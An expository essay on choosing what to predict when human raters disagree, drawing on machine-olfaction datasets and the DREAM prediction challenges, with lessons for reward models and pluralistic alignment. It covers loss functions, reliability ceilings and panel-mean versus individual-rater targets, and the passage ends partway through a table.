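# Predicting subjective human judgments when raters disagree: lessons from machine olfaction for reward models and pluralistic alignment

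## Odor ratings and the choice of what to predict

Many machine-learning models predict human judgments, such as how pleasant a smell is, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. They learn from judgments supplied by people, called raters, who often disagree about the same item. When raters disagree, the model's builder must choose a learning target, the quantity the model should predict. It could be the average over a group, one person's judgment, or the whole spread of judgments across the group. Machine olfaction, the prediction of how substances smell to people, is a good field for studying this choice because its researchers have published ratings from dozens of people who smelled the same hundreds of molecules, some of them twice. They have also run open competitions on those ratings.

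A panel of 49 people rated how well the word "garlic" fit the smell of cyclopentanethiol, a molecule that contains sulfur, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Researchers call such a word an odor descriptor. Li, Panwar and colleagues (2017) report in *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* that 16 of the 49 did not apply "garlic" at all and 9 rated it 100. The table's values for the other 24 people are made up for illustration.

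| Rating for "garlic" | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of raters | 16 | 6 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 9 |

The panel mean, the average rating of one item over all raters in the group, is 43 in this version. Only the six raters at 40 are within ten points of it. The made-up values matter little here, because the mean would lie between 19 and 67 whatever ratings from 1 to 99 the 24 raters gave. It would therefore be about 19 points or more from all 25 raters at the two ends of the scale.

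A physical measurement could help settle such a dispute about color or pitch, because wavelength largely predicts the color people see and frequency the tone they hear. Chemical structure gives no comparable prediction of smell (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017, *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules*). No reliable instrument measures odor perception either, so Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) treat trained human panels as the gold standard in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*. "Electronic noses", which are arrays of chemical sensors, don't remove the need for human ratings. In *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size*, Zarzo (2011) describes one whose estimates of pleasantness correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of 21 odorants, after its makers had calibrated it on human ratings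 of 76 others.

Two raters who disagree may also both be right. People have different sets of working odor receptors, which changes what they perceive, as Keller and Vosshall (2016) note in *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*. Raters can also use the same word differently. The untrained raters in that study used "musky" for unpleasant body odors, while perfumers use it for a family of pleasant base notes. Two ratings can differ because of the raters' receptors, their vocabulary or how they use the rating scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

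### The main datasets

For decades most modeling work relied on an atlas that the chemist Andrew Dravnieks published in 1985. It covers 160 samples, 144 of them single compounds, and 146 descriptors. According to ASTM's *Atlas of Odor Character Profiles* (1992), between 120 and 140 panelists scored each descriptor from 0 to 5, and the compilers pooled the scores. Their main index, "percentage of applicability", is the geometric mean of the percentage of panelists who used the word and the total score as a percentage of the maximum possible.

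$$\text{applicability} = \sqrt{\text{percent usage} \times \text{percent of maximum score}}$$

If 40% of a panel use "garlic" and all of them give it a 5, the maximum, then percent usage and percent score are both 40, and so is the index. If 80% use the word but give it only 1.25 on average, usage is 80 and the score is 20% of the maximum, but the index is again 40. The atlas also lists percent usage, so a reader can tell these two panels apart. But the pooled figures don't show whether the same people smelled garlic in one sample and the next. ASTM also recommended using the profiles to select panelists, by separating those who perceive odors as the majority does from those who don't, which treats the group's answer as the standard.

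Two trade lists, GoodScents and Leffingwell, cover far more molecules but hold even less information about disagreement. Experts, usually working perfumers, gave each molecule a set of descriptors. *Machine Learning for Scent* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2019) merged the 3,786 molecules in GoodScents with the 3,561 in Leffingwell. Because 2,317 molecules were in both lists, the merged dataset had 5,030 molecules, with 138 descriptors kept. A molecule in both lists received every descriptor from either one. If only one list included "fruity" for a molecule, the merged dataset labeled it fruity and did not record the disagreement.

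Kampakis and Rovai (2026), in *What an odour descriptor corpus can and cannot measure*, compared the two lists on 2,225 shared molecules and 111 shared descriptors, and found identical sets of descriptors for only 5.3% of the molecules. Their statistical analysis suggests that the lists mostly agree on which molecules fit a descriptor but differ in how readily it is applied. Neither list records individual observers' responses, so nobody can tell from a label what share of people chose that descriptor.

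Keller and Vosshall kept each person's ratings separate so that averaging would not hide the variation between people. They recruited untrained adults from around New York to smell 480 molecules at two concentrations each. They repeated 20 of the molecules at both concentrations, which brought the total to 1,000 stimuli per person over ten visits. Sixty-one people finished. The researchers dropped the six who performed worst on two checks, one of which was how consistently a person rated the intensity of repeated stimuli, and analyzed the other 55.

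Raters moved sliders that the software converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For familiarity, intensity and pleasantness (also called hedonic or valence ratings), the slider started at 50 and people had to move it. For each of 20 descriptors, it started at 0 and people could leave it there. A zero for "garlic" may therefore mean that a rater considered the word and rejected it, or that the rater never touched the slider. This ambiguity surely accounts for some of the apparent disagreement over descriptors. Over the 1,000 stimuli, one person applied descriptors 508 times and another 9,678 times. Three people never used "fish", while one used it for 505 stimuli.

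The Keller-Vosshall data cover about a thousand stimuli per person but only 55 people. In a newer dataset, described in *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* (Bierling et al., 2025), 1,227 people in Germany each smelled ten of 74 odors. That gives well over a hundred ratings per odor on average, which is plenty for estimating how ratings vary across a population, but ten odors per person are too few to learn much about any individual.

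### The design of the first DREAM competition

DREAM (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) organizes open modeling contests in biology and medicine. Its first olfaction contest ran in 2015, and Keller and colleagues published the results in 2017. The organizers used the Keller-Vosshall ratings, in which 49 people rated 476 molecules on 21 attributes: intensity, pleasantness and 19 of the descriptors. They gave the teams 4,884 computed chemical features for each molecule. The teams trained their models on the ratings of 338 molecules. The organizers used the ratings of another 69 to score a public leaderboard, released those ratings to the teams near the end, and kept the ratings of the last 69 hidden for the final test.

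DREAM Challenges set two tasks on the same ratings. One was to predict each of the 49 people's ratings on every attribute, a total of 1,029 numbers per molecule. The other was to predict the mean of the 49 ratings on each attribute and their standard deviation (how widely they spread around the mean), a total of 42 numbers per molecule. The molecules, people and chemical features were the same in both tasks, so the contest comes close to an experiment on the choice of what to predict.

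The individual task asked teams to predict how the same raters would rate new molecules, so it didn't test predictions for people whose ratings the teams had never seen. The organizers also scored entries by correlation with the actual ratings. A correlation over one person's molecules doesn't change if that person rates everything ten points higher, so the score doesn't reflect one of the ways raters differ.

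### What a single rating contains

It helps to write a rating as a sum. Let $y_{ijt}$ be the rating that person $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$:

$$y_{ijt} = m_i + b_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

- $m_i$ is the item average, the mean rating that the whole population of raters would give this item.
- $b_j$ is the rater offset, the amount by which this person rates above or below other people in general. It averages to zero over raters.
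- $p_{ij}$ is the personal reaction, this person's lasting departure on this particular item from what the item average and the offset would lead one to expect. It averages to zero over raters for each item, and over items for each rater.
- $e_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, whatever changes when the same person rates the same item again.

Suppose the item average for "garlic" is 43, and one rater tends to score 7 points high and has a lasting extra reaction of 20 points to this molecule. Her stable rating is 70. On one visit noise adds 10 points and she gives 80; on another it subtracts 8 and she gives 62. The residual, her score minus the item average and her own offset, is 30 the first time and 12 the second, while her personal reaction is 20 both times. We can't separate $p$ from $e$ with one rating per person, so the twenty repeated molecules are more useful than their number suggests.

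Noise in these ratings includes order and practice effects as well as accidental errors. Keller and Vosshall expect a moderately pleasant odor to get a higher rating after several foul ones than after several lovely ones. They randomized the order for each person, so such effects average out in the pooled data but remain in each individual's ratings. For practice, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) fits a statistical model of rater behavior to 100 people from the Bierling data. The estimate of how sharply these people distinguished odors rose from about 0.86 at the first odor to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth.

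*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) separates several forms that the personal reaction could take. People may agree on which qualities are good but weight them differently. Some may prefer the opposite end of a quality that most people like. Or a person may react to one item in a way that no shared quality predicts. These differences matter for modeling because a model can use a person's weights to predict how they will rate a molecule they have never smelled, while a reaction peculiar to one molecule doesn't help it predict their ratings of others.

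The sum is a simplification. Li and colleagues found that one rater often gave intensity ratings of 100 while another stayed around 50. A rater who uses only the middle of the scale differs from others more by a factor than by a constant, and the formula includes the remaining difference in $p_{ij}$, as if it were taste.

Test-retest correlation measures how closely a rater or panel agrees with itself when rating the same items again. It can differ greatly between a person and a group. Lee and colleagues required each member of their trained panel to have an individual test-retest correlation above 0.35, among other conditions, and the averaged ratings of 15 such panelists had a test-retest correlation of 0.80.

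Split-half reliability is how closely the averages of two random halves of a panel agree. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, divided raters into random halves and computed each molecule's average intensity, pleasantness and familiarity within each half. They used these averages to calculate the distance between every pair of molecules, then correlated the two sets of distances. Over 1,000 random divisions, the median correlation was 0.743 for the Keller-Vosshall raters and 0.855 for the Bierling raters.

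Split-half reliability can be high even when individuals agree only weakly. If any two raters correlate at only 0.2, the averages of two groups of 27 should correlate at about 0.87, by standard formulas.

Researchers use these statistics to estimate how well a model could possibly do. Let $R$ be the test-retest correlation, which under the formula above is the share of variance that is stable. A model that predicted the stable part exactly would correlate with a single noisy rating at $\sqrt{R}$, so with $R = 0.36$ the limit is 0.6. Kampakis and Rovai correctly use the square root, with a split-half estimate for the whole panel. Keller and colleagues instead use a person's test-retest correlation itself as the limit, on the grounds that no model should match a rating better than a second trial with the same person and stimulus. A model can do better than the second trial, however, because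 that trial has its own noise and a model's prediction need not have any. Their statement that their individual predictions came close to the theoretical optimum therefore relies on a limit that is too low.

A large panel's mean rating estimates $m_i$, because the offsets, personal reactions and noise average out. An individual-rater model predicts what a particular person would say, which is $m_i + b_j + p_{ij}$. The spread of ratings for an item combines offsets, personal reactions and noise, so a wide spread doesn't prove lasting disagreement, since even identical raters would differ somewhat because of noise.

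### How the loss function selects the target

A model arrives at one of these targets partly through its loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a prediction is. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Suppose it must give a single number $q$ for "garlic" in the table above. With squared error, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (y_j - q)^2$$

and its slope with respect to $q$ is zero exactly where $q$ equals the mean, 43. With absolute error, $|y_j - q|$, raising $q$ by one point adds a point of error for every rater below it and removes one for every rater above it. These balance at the median, the middle rating, which is 40.

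The mean and median are nearly equal here, but they can differ widely. Li and colleagues mention 2-acetylpyridine, for which about half the raters scored "warm" at 0 and the rest perceived some warmth. If 25 people rated it 0 and 24 rated it 60, the mean would be 29 and the median 0. If one person then changed their rating from 0 to 60, the mean would rise to 31 and the median to 60. Absolute error would be a poor choice for such an evenly split panel because one rater can change the median this much, and squared error would favor a mean that no rater gave.

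Log loss works differently. The model gives a probability $q_k$ to each rating category $k$ and pays a penalty of $-\log q_k$ for the category a rater actually chose. If a share $p_k$ of raters choose category $k$, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

This exceeds its value at $q = p$ by $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The best prediction is therefore the whole distribution, which for the table is 33% at 0, 12% at each of the four middle values and 18% at 100. A training label that records such shares instead of a single answer is called a soft label. The drawback is that someone has to cut a 0-to-100 slider into categories, and plain log loss ignores their order. If a rater chose 100, the loss is the same whether the model put its remaining probability on 80 or on 20.

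The standard deviation that DREAM requested gives more information than a single number but less than a full distribution. The panel in the table has a standard deviation of 38. A panel split into two camps, with half its members at 5 and half at 81, would have the same mean and standard deviation, even though the panel in the table is not split into camps.

The inputs and labels matter as much as the loss. Under squared error, a model given only the molecule learns to predict the average rating across raters. If the model is also given the rater's identity, or if each person has a separate model, the same loss yields that person's expected rating. Li and colleagues fit a separate model for each person and attribute, 1,029 in all for 49 people and 21 attributes. They won the individual task with training labels that were 20% the person's own rating and 80% the panel mean. For a rater who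 gave "garlic" 100 in the table, the model would train toward 54.

Log loss recovers the distribution of whatever labels the model is trained on. Lee and colleagues used a weighted form of it to train their model on the GoodScents and Leffingwell labels. Each molecule in that data has one merged set of labels, so an output of 0.6 for "fruity" would reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the merged set includes "fruity", not the share of people who smell fruit.

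### The same choice in reward models

A reward model is a predictor of human judgments that developers use to train another AI system. Developers usually show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit the reward model to these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula to relate scores to choices, so that it can score any new answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score high. Raters disagree about answers as they do about the smell of garlic. One wants a short reply and another wants every step. Developers can have the score represent the average rater, fit separate scores for separate people, or use a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible scores with their probabilities. This choice matters more than it does for smell because the chatbot is trained to get high scores, so a preference left out of the score doesn't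 influence its training. The choice is central to pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values and preferences.

Defenders of the panel mean argue that averaging removes noise and differences in how people use the scale, leaving the part of a judgment most worth predicting. Advocates of individual-rater models, whom language researchers call perspectivists, reply that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, so a model should predict each person's rating. Others want the model to predict the spread of ratings, because how much a group disagrees about an item is a fact about that item, and a model can predict it without knowing who is asking.

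## The case for predicting the panel average

Researchers who predict the panel mean do so because individual ratings are erratic and panel averages vary much less. According to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, a review of smell research, Dravnieks's averaged odor profiles were similar across different sets of raters. Because no instrument can measure a smell, a stable average is also the closest thing to a correct answer. In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception*, the 2022 preprint of their 2023 paper, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues call group averages "our best avenue to establish the ground-truth odor character" of new molecules.

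A stable quantity is also easier to use. Two laboratories can compare results only if each would get roughly the same answer from a different panel. A perfume company sells one formula to all its customers and can't adjust it for each person. And if we know nothing about a particular person, the average is the best single guess at their rating under squared error. People can disagree, as long as they share some part of their reaction and that part depends on the molecule in a way a model can learn.

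### Pleasantness from molecular structure

Khan and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting odor pleasantness from odorant structure*, argued that the shared part is large and that chemistry explains some of it. They began with the descriptor scores in Dravnieks's atlas and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the odors differed most. Odors described as "sweet" and "flowery" fell at one end and "rancid" and "sickening" ones at the other, so the researchers took this axis to be pleasantness. As a check, they had a panel judge nine of the odorants, and pairs farther apart on the axis also tended to differ more in rated pleasantness.

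They then repeated the procedure using only chemistry. They computed 1,513 physical and chemical features for 1,565 odorants and found the combination of features that varied most across them. This calculation used no smell ratings, yet Zarzo reports a correlation of 0.49 between the positions of the atlas's 144 single compounds on this chemical axis and their pleasantness scores. The main way molecules differ is thus related to the main way smells differ.

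A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in pleasantness. The number of non-hydrogen atoms, a simple measure of molecular size, had one of the largest weights on the chemical axis. In the DREAM data, Keller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between size and pleasantness, and a linear model inspired by Khan's predicted pleasantness less well than the best contest entry.

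Khan's team also tested their predictions on 50 odors that were new to the raters, who were Americans, Jewish Israelis and Muslim-Arab Israelis. The ratings fit the predictions closely, according to the university's account, published by Medical Xpress as *Pleasant odors perceived the same by different cultures* (2007). Khan suggested there that the finding might extend to animals, since "methane is methane for dogs as well as people." The paper calls pleasantness only partially innate, and Khan mentioned the Swedish fondness for fermented herring as an example of a learned preference.

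Cultures can agree on average even when the individuals within them disagree. Suppose that in each of three countries, half the raters give an odor 80 and the other half give it 20. All three national averages are 50, but every rater is 30 points away from the average. Comparing national averages can therefore show that the average doesn't depend much on culture, but not how much people within a culture differ.

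### The DREAM predictions of the panel mean

The first DREAM contest tested the panel-mean view more strictly, on 69 hidden molecules. The best predictions of the 49-person mean correlated with the actual mean at 0.78 for intensity, 0.71 for pleasantness and 0.55 for the 19 descriptors taken together. The correlations for individual people's ratings were lower, at 0.56, 0.41 and 0.21. Squaring the panel-mean correlations gives about 61%, 50% and 30% of variance explained.

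Some words were much easier to predict than others, with "garlic", "sweet", "fruit", "spices" and "burnt" among the easiest and "musky", "chemical" and "urinous" among the hardest. Keller and Vosshall had expected chemistry to predict only words with an unambiguous reference smell. They gave "garlic" as an example of a specific word and "spices" as a vague one. The success with "spices" suggests that a panel's average use of a word can be predictable even when different people associate it with different smells.

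The models also learned chemically plausible patterns. They predicted higher "garlic" and "burnt" ratings for molecules containing sulfur, and higher "bakery" ratings for molecules similar to vanillin. Reaching 80% of the models' best accuracy took only one chemical feature for "fish", but 15 for intensity.

There is good evidence that the average of the 49-person panel carries over to new people, which it must do to be of much use beyond the panel. Keller and colleagues trained models on random groups of 25 raters, and the models consistently predicted the average of the other 24. They also tested a model on 403 new volunteers, who had rated the intensity and pleasantness of 47 molecules, and it predicted those averages well too. The evidence is weaker for new molecules, because 32 of the 47 had also been in the original study, and it doesn't cover the descriptors, which the volunteers hadn't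 rated.

When the contest organizers combined all the teams' models, the predicted profile of 21 attributes correlated above 0.9 with the actual profile for 44 of the 69 hidden molecules. But most profiles look alike, so a high correlation doesn't show that the models could tell molecules apart. The similarity is probably because most descriptors average near zero, while intensity and pleasantness average near the middle of the scale. So the organizers also checked whether each predicted profile was closer to the right molecule's actual profile than to any other molecule's, and found that 14 of the 69 were. Guessing would get about one right, so the models had learned something specific to individual molecules, but the other 55 predictions fit a wrong molecule better.

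### How the principal odor map works

The DREAM teams mostly used chemical features that existing software computes. Lee and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network, which learns its own features from a molecule's structure.

1. The model receives the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Each atom comes with a short list of numbers, such as its atomic number, its charge and its count of attached hydrogens. Each bond comes with a few as well, such as whether it belongs to a ring.
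2. In "message passing", the model updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbors, and does this several times. Cyclopentanethiol, the garlic-smelling molecule from the first section, has a sulfur atom attached to a ring of five carbons. After one round, the sulfur's numbers reflect the carbon beside it. After three, they reflect the whole ring. Training determines how the updates combine the numbers, so the model can learn which arrangements of atoms matter for smell.
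3. The model sums the results over all atoms and passes the totals through more layers, which end in 256 numbers. These are the molecule's coordinates on the principal odor map, where molecules that smell alike should lie close together.
4. A last layer converts the coordinates into 138 outputs between 0 and 1, one for each word in the merged GoodScents and Leffingwell lists.

The training labels were the yes-or-no entries in those lists. On molecules held out of training, the model had an AUROC of 0.89, which means that given one molecule with a label and one without it, the model gives the labeled one the higher output about 89% of the time. A random forest, an older kind of model, scored 0.85 with standard chemical features.

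The model learned from expert trade descriptions, not panel averages. Its developers then tested it against the average ratings of a panel of trained amateurs. This is a harder test than using molecules held out from the same trade descriptions, since the model can't succeed by copying the habits of the experts who wrote them.

### The test against a trained panel

For the test, the researchers deliberately chose 400 difficult molecules that were not in the training data. Some resembled a known odorant but were predicted to lack its smell. Others resembled no known molecule with their predicted smell.

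The panelists trained over five video sessions to use 55 odor words, with a reference for each, such as garlic powder for "garlic" and a crayon for "waxy". At least 15 panelists smelled each molecule twice. Each time, they chose the words that applied and scored them from 1 to 5. The panel's test-retest correlation of 0.80 was higher than that of the DREAM averages, even though the panel was smaller.

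The researchers dropped 80 molecules before scoring, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was contaminated. The reasons listed in the preprint account for only 70 of the 80. For each of the remaining 320, they compared the model's output and each panelist's ratings with the panel mean. The model was closer to the panel mean than the median panelist was for 53% of the molecules, compared with 41% for the random forest.

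With 320 molecules, the standard error on 53% is about three percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The description of the model in the preprint's discussion as "roughly on par with the median human panelist" is fair. In the abstract of the published version, Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model's profiles matched the panel mean more closely than the median panelist's did. That abstract also gives the number of molecules as 400, which is how many the panel smelled, but the preprint's 53% is based on 320.

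Averaging removes errors that vary from rater to rater but keeps the ones that raters share, so a panel average can be stable and still wrong about what it is meant to describe. The contaminated samples show how this can happen. The researchers had an expert sniff the separated components of 50 samples. The named molecule alone caused the smell in 12 of them, contaminants caused it in 18, both contributed in 16, and the cause was unclear in 4. The panel described one compound as buttery, sweet and dairy, but the smell came from a trace of diacetyl, a well-known buttery odorant. A second panel would very likely have given the same description. If raters of chatbot answers all believe the same confidently stated mistake, their average will be just as stable.

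### What "human-level" means here

The published abstract calls the model "as reliable as a human in describing odor quality". This is true only in the narrow sense that reliability is measured by closeness to the panel average, and one person's ratings are a poor guide to that average.

To see how poor, take one descriptor and compare ratings across many molecules. In the formula from the first section, the ratings of two people have only the item average $m$ in common, because personal reactions and noise are separate for each person. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters, then

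$$\rho = \text{corr}(y_j, y_k) = \frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{Var}(y)}, \qquad \text{corr}(y_j, m) = \frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{sd}(m)\,\text{sd}(y)} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If two raters correlate at 0.25, each correlates with the item average at 0.5. A model that reaches 0.51 therefore predicts that average better than the typical rater does.

If that model's errors are unrelated to how one person's ratings differ from the average, its predictions correlate with that person's ratings at 0.51 times 0.5, or about 0.26. A stranger's ratings would do almost as well, at 0.25. Even a model that predicted the item average perfectly would reach only 0.5, which explains a quarter of the variance in that person's ratings. So a model can be "human-level" at predicting the average without matching anyone's experience of a smell.

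A value of 0.25 is realistic for this panel. If the average of 15 people correlates with itself at 0.80, the standard formula implies a correlation between two people's single ratings of about 0.21 at most. Averaging each person's two ratings, as the researchers did, would raise it somewhat. The model's scores are also consistent with 0.25. Of twelve chemical classes, the model and the panelists both did best on molecules that contain sulfur, where the correlation with the panel mean was 0.52.

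*Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* similarly reports that an electronic nose predicted the pleasantness of new odors about as accurately as a new human smeller would, for both Israeli and Ethiopian raters. This is useful if the alternative is to ask one stranger, but matching a stranger's accuracy is a weak standard for predicting what a particular person will like.

The panel test may have favored the panelists over the principal odor map. The preprint compares every panelist with the same panel mean and doesn't describe leaving out that panelist's own ratings. If they were included, each panelist supplied about a fifteenth of their own target. With a correlation of 0.25 between raters, a panelist would then correlate with the panel mean at about 0.55, compared with 0.45 if their ratings were left out. To match a panelist, the model would need a correlation of 0.60 with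 the item average instead of 0.50.

The researchers also screened the panelists, inviting 18 of the 26 people who started training to join the panel. Besides passing the 0.35 test-retest minimum, panelists had to choose reasonable labels for common odorants, such as "mint" for (−)-carvone. Requiring self-consistency removes noisy raters, which should leave panelists who are better guides to the average. Requiring reasonable labels is more questionable. A person with unusual receptors might smell something other than mint every time, and would fail for disagreeing despite being consistent. The resulting mean describes how trained people with a typical sense of smell use a standard vocabulary. A fragrance company may want that, but it isn't an estimate of how the public smells things.

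### Avery Gilbert's objections

The smell scientist Avery Gilbert criticized the DREAM results when they came out, in a post on the blog First Nerve titled *Can We Predict a Molecule's Smell from Its Physical Characteristics?* (2017). Gilbert had worked with Keller and Vosshall on an earlier study and liked the size of the new dataset, but thought that 19 words were far too few. A standard wine aroma wheel has 86 terms and a coffee lexicon has 85. The DREAM list also mixed specific words ("garlic") with broad ("spices") and ambiguous ones ("chemical"). Since the contest ranked models on those words, the models' success was tied to that list. Predicting "sandalwood" would require having another panel rate all 476 molecules and then retraining the models.

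Gilbert also doubted that industry needed the predictions. Fragrance companies have panels that smell new molecules, and they look for something particular, such as a cheaper sandalwood or a musk that is safe for the environment, rather than searching at random. They then choose molecules based on cost, safety, stability and patents.

Keller and colleagues had already acknowledged that their models covered only the 21 attributes, though they wrote that the approach would work for any attribute that people had rated. A year later, several of them published *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants* (Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2018), which used numerical representations of word meaning to predict ratings on many words from ratings on a small set of general ones. It reports an accuracy above 0.5 for up to 70 descriptors. Together with the 138 outputs of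 the principal odor map, this result makes the complaint about 19 words much weaker.

A related complaint has held up better. *More than meets the AI* objects that Dravnieks's atlas is a trade lexicon, made to help companies communicate, and not a psychological database. This is unfair to the atlas, which pooled the scores of real panelists, but it describes GoodScents and Leffingwell well, and the principal odor map learned from them. Keller and Vosshall add that the atlas's descriptors come from the United States of the 1980s and are going out of date. A panel mean always depends on the vocabulary the panel was given, and a different vocabulary could change which smells appear alike.

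The modelers' best argument for the usefulness of their work is scale. Lee and colleagues mapped about 500,000 potential odorants, most of which nobody has ever made, and estimate that their panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to rate them all. A model can at least produce a shortlist of candidates for that cheaper sandalwood, although a chemist still has to make them and a panel still has to smell them. International Flavors & Fragrances helped sponsor the DREAM contest, so at least part of the industry was interested in the problem Gilbert compared to a windmill.

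### Averages as the answer key in recent work

Most smells outside the laboratory are mixtures of many molecules. *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) describes a second DREAM contest, in which teams predicted how different two mixtures smell on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data came from 507 pairs in earlier studies. For the hidden test, 34 people smelled three vials at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers collected about 140 trials for each of 46 pairs, or roughly four per person per pair. Four trials provide very little information about how one person perceives a pair, so this method makes pooling responses across people almost unavoidable.

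Four teams tied for first place. The organizers then averaged the predictions of six teams, and the combined model beat each of them, with a correlation of 0.57. When the organizers kept only the "semantic" features, which are predicted odor words for the molecules in each mixture and numbers closely related to those words, the correlation rose to 0.61. With only the other features, mainly chemical ones, it was 0.41.

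With only 46 pairs in the test, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.34 to 0.74, so the step from 0.57 to 0.61 means little by itself. The test also mixed three kinds of pairs. Within each kind, the combined model's correlation was only 0.38 to 0.45, so some of the 0.57 came from telling the kinds apart. The advantage of semantic features is more believable because it appeared again on 50 new pairs rated by different people, where the semantic model reached 0.54 and the model without semantic features was near chance.

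This is some of the best evidence for the panel-average view. Many of the semantic features came from the principal odor map, which learned from expert labels for single molecules, yet they helped predict how other people would compare mixtures. A target that was merely a compromise among conflicting ratings would be unlikely to transfer so well. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* also supports this view, because it finds that odor maps from different methods share much of their structure. For example, the coordinates of the principal odor map can be predicted from those of another model, DeepNose, with a correlation of 0.85. This support is weaker, since models that learn from similar labels would converge to some extent anyway.

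Predictions of the panel average could still improve a lot. On the 50 new pairs, the panel's average ratings had a test-retest correlation of 0.74, which Satarifard and colleagues treat as the ceiling. But the square-root rule from the first section gives a ceiling of at least 0.86.

Tests of language models now use averages as the answer key too. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,010 questions about smell and tested 21 configurations of language models on them. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.4% overall. On average, the models scored about 7 points higher when given a compound's common name than when given a notation for its structure, which suggests that they rely largely on what people have written about named substances.

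Two of the benchmark's eight tasks use the mean ratings from the first DREAM contest. In one, the model must pick the more pleasant of two molecules, meaning the one with the higher mean rating. The best configurations got about 75% right, against 50% for guessing. When models rated molecules on the 0-to-100 scale, the best correlation with the human means was about 0.60, not far below the 0.71 that specialized models reached in the contest.

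Makri and colleagues required the two means to differ by at least 10 points, which makes the answer fairly reliable for the panel as a whole but much less reliable for individual people. Suppose two molecules average 55 and 45, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 40 across people. About 40% of people would then prefer the molecule that the benchmark counts as less pleasant, and a language model that correctly described their tastes would get the question wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their questions don't capture individual and cultural variation.

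## The case for predicting each rater

People who want to predict each rater point out that only individuals smell things, and a panel's average may match none of its members' perceptions. In the first section's example of a panel split over the word "warm", the mean of 29 was about 30 points from everyone's rating. Many uses also concern one person. Somebody choosing a perfume wants to know whether they will like it, and the average opinion of 49 New Yorkers is only a rough guide. Some AI developers build a reward model for each user for the same reasons.

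Jesgarzewsky, Bierling and Croy (2026) argue in *Decoding odor responses* that averaging and trained panels make ratings more reliable but discard variation that may matter. Humans have about 400 working types of odor receptor, and each person expresses only about two-thirds of them. Some people rate the smell of feces as more pleasant than vanilla. In the experiment behind *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space*, each participant had to pick the two best-fitting words from a list of twelve for each odor. Every word was picked at least once for every odor, though the requirement to pick exactly two may account for some of this.

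*Chemical features mining provides new descriptive structure-odor relationships* describes a "glass ceiling of olfactory diversity", meaning that chemistry predicts a smell less accurately the more people disagree about it. For defenders of the panel mean, this is a reason to concentrate on what people share. Advocates of individual-rater models can reply that people most need their own predictions where they disagree. But according to the same passage, one person's perception of a smell can also vary, which is a harder problem for individual-rater models.

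### How well the DREAM models predicted individuals

Eighteen teams entered the individual task of the first DREAM contest. The best correlations between predicted and individual ratings were 0.56 for intensity, 0.41 for pleasantness and 0.21 for the 19 descriptors, which correspond to about 31%, 17% and 4% of the variance. All three are far above chance, but the descriptor predictions would be of little help to someone who wants to know what a molecule will smell like to them.

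Some people were much easier to predict than others. Keller and colleagues report that the best-predicted person's ratings correlated above 0.5 with the predictions for 16 of the 21 attributes. Some of that is luck, because a correlation across 69 molecules has a standard error of about 0.12. Even if everyone were equally predictable, the highest of 49 people's correlations would typically be about 0.27 above the true value.

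It's also unclear how much the models learned about individuals. The attributes that were easiest to predict for individuals were nearly the same as those that were easiest for the panel mean. A rough calculation suggests that most of the models' accuracy for individuals came from the part of the ratings that people share. Higashi finds that the average of other people's pleasantness ratings correlates with one person's ratings at about 0.51. The best DREAM predictions of mean pleasantness correlated with the actual mean at 0.71. If the errors in these predictions are unrelated to personal taste, the predictions should correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.51 × 0.71, or 0.36. This is only approximate, because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of molecules, but it suggests that a model with no information about the person could come close to 0.41.

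### The limit set by raters' own inconsistency

The rater in the first section rated the same molecule 80 for "garlic" on one visit and 62 on another. A model that receives only the molecule and her identity has the same inputs both times, so it has to make the same prediction. Its best prediction is 71, which is wrong by 9 points on each visit. More data or a better model would not reduce this error.

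Keller and colleagues measured this inconsistency with the 20 molecules that everyone rated twice. For each attribute, they compared people's test-retest correlation with the correlation between a model's predictions and the ratings. Across attributes, the model's correlation rose with the test-retest correlation at a slope of 0.80 ± 0.02. They expected a perfect model to have a slope of 1, so they concluded that theirs was close to optimal.

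The true limit is the square root of the test-retest correlation $R$ (see the first section), which changes the conclusion a lot. A model on their line has a correlation of $0.80R$ with the ratings, so it explains a fraction $0.64R^2$ of the ratings' variance. The stable share of that variance is $R$, so the model explains a fraction $0.64R$ of the stable variance.

| Test-retest correlation | Model's correlation at slope 0.80 | True limit | Share of stable variance explained |
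| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 26% |
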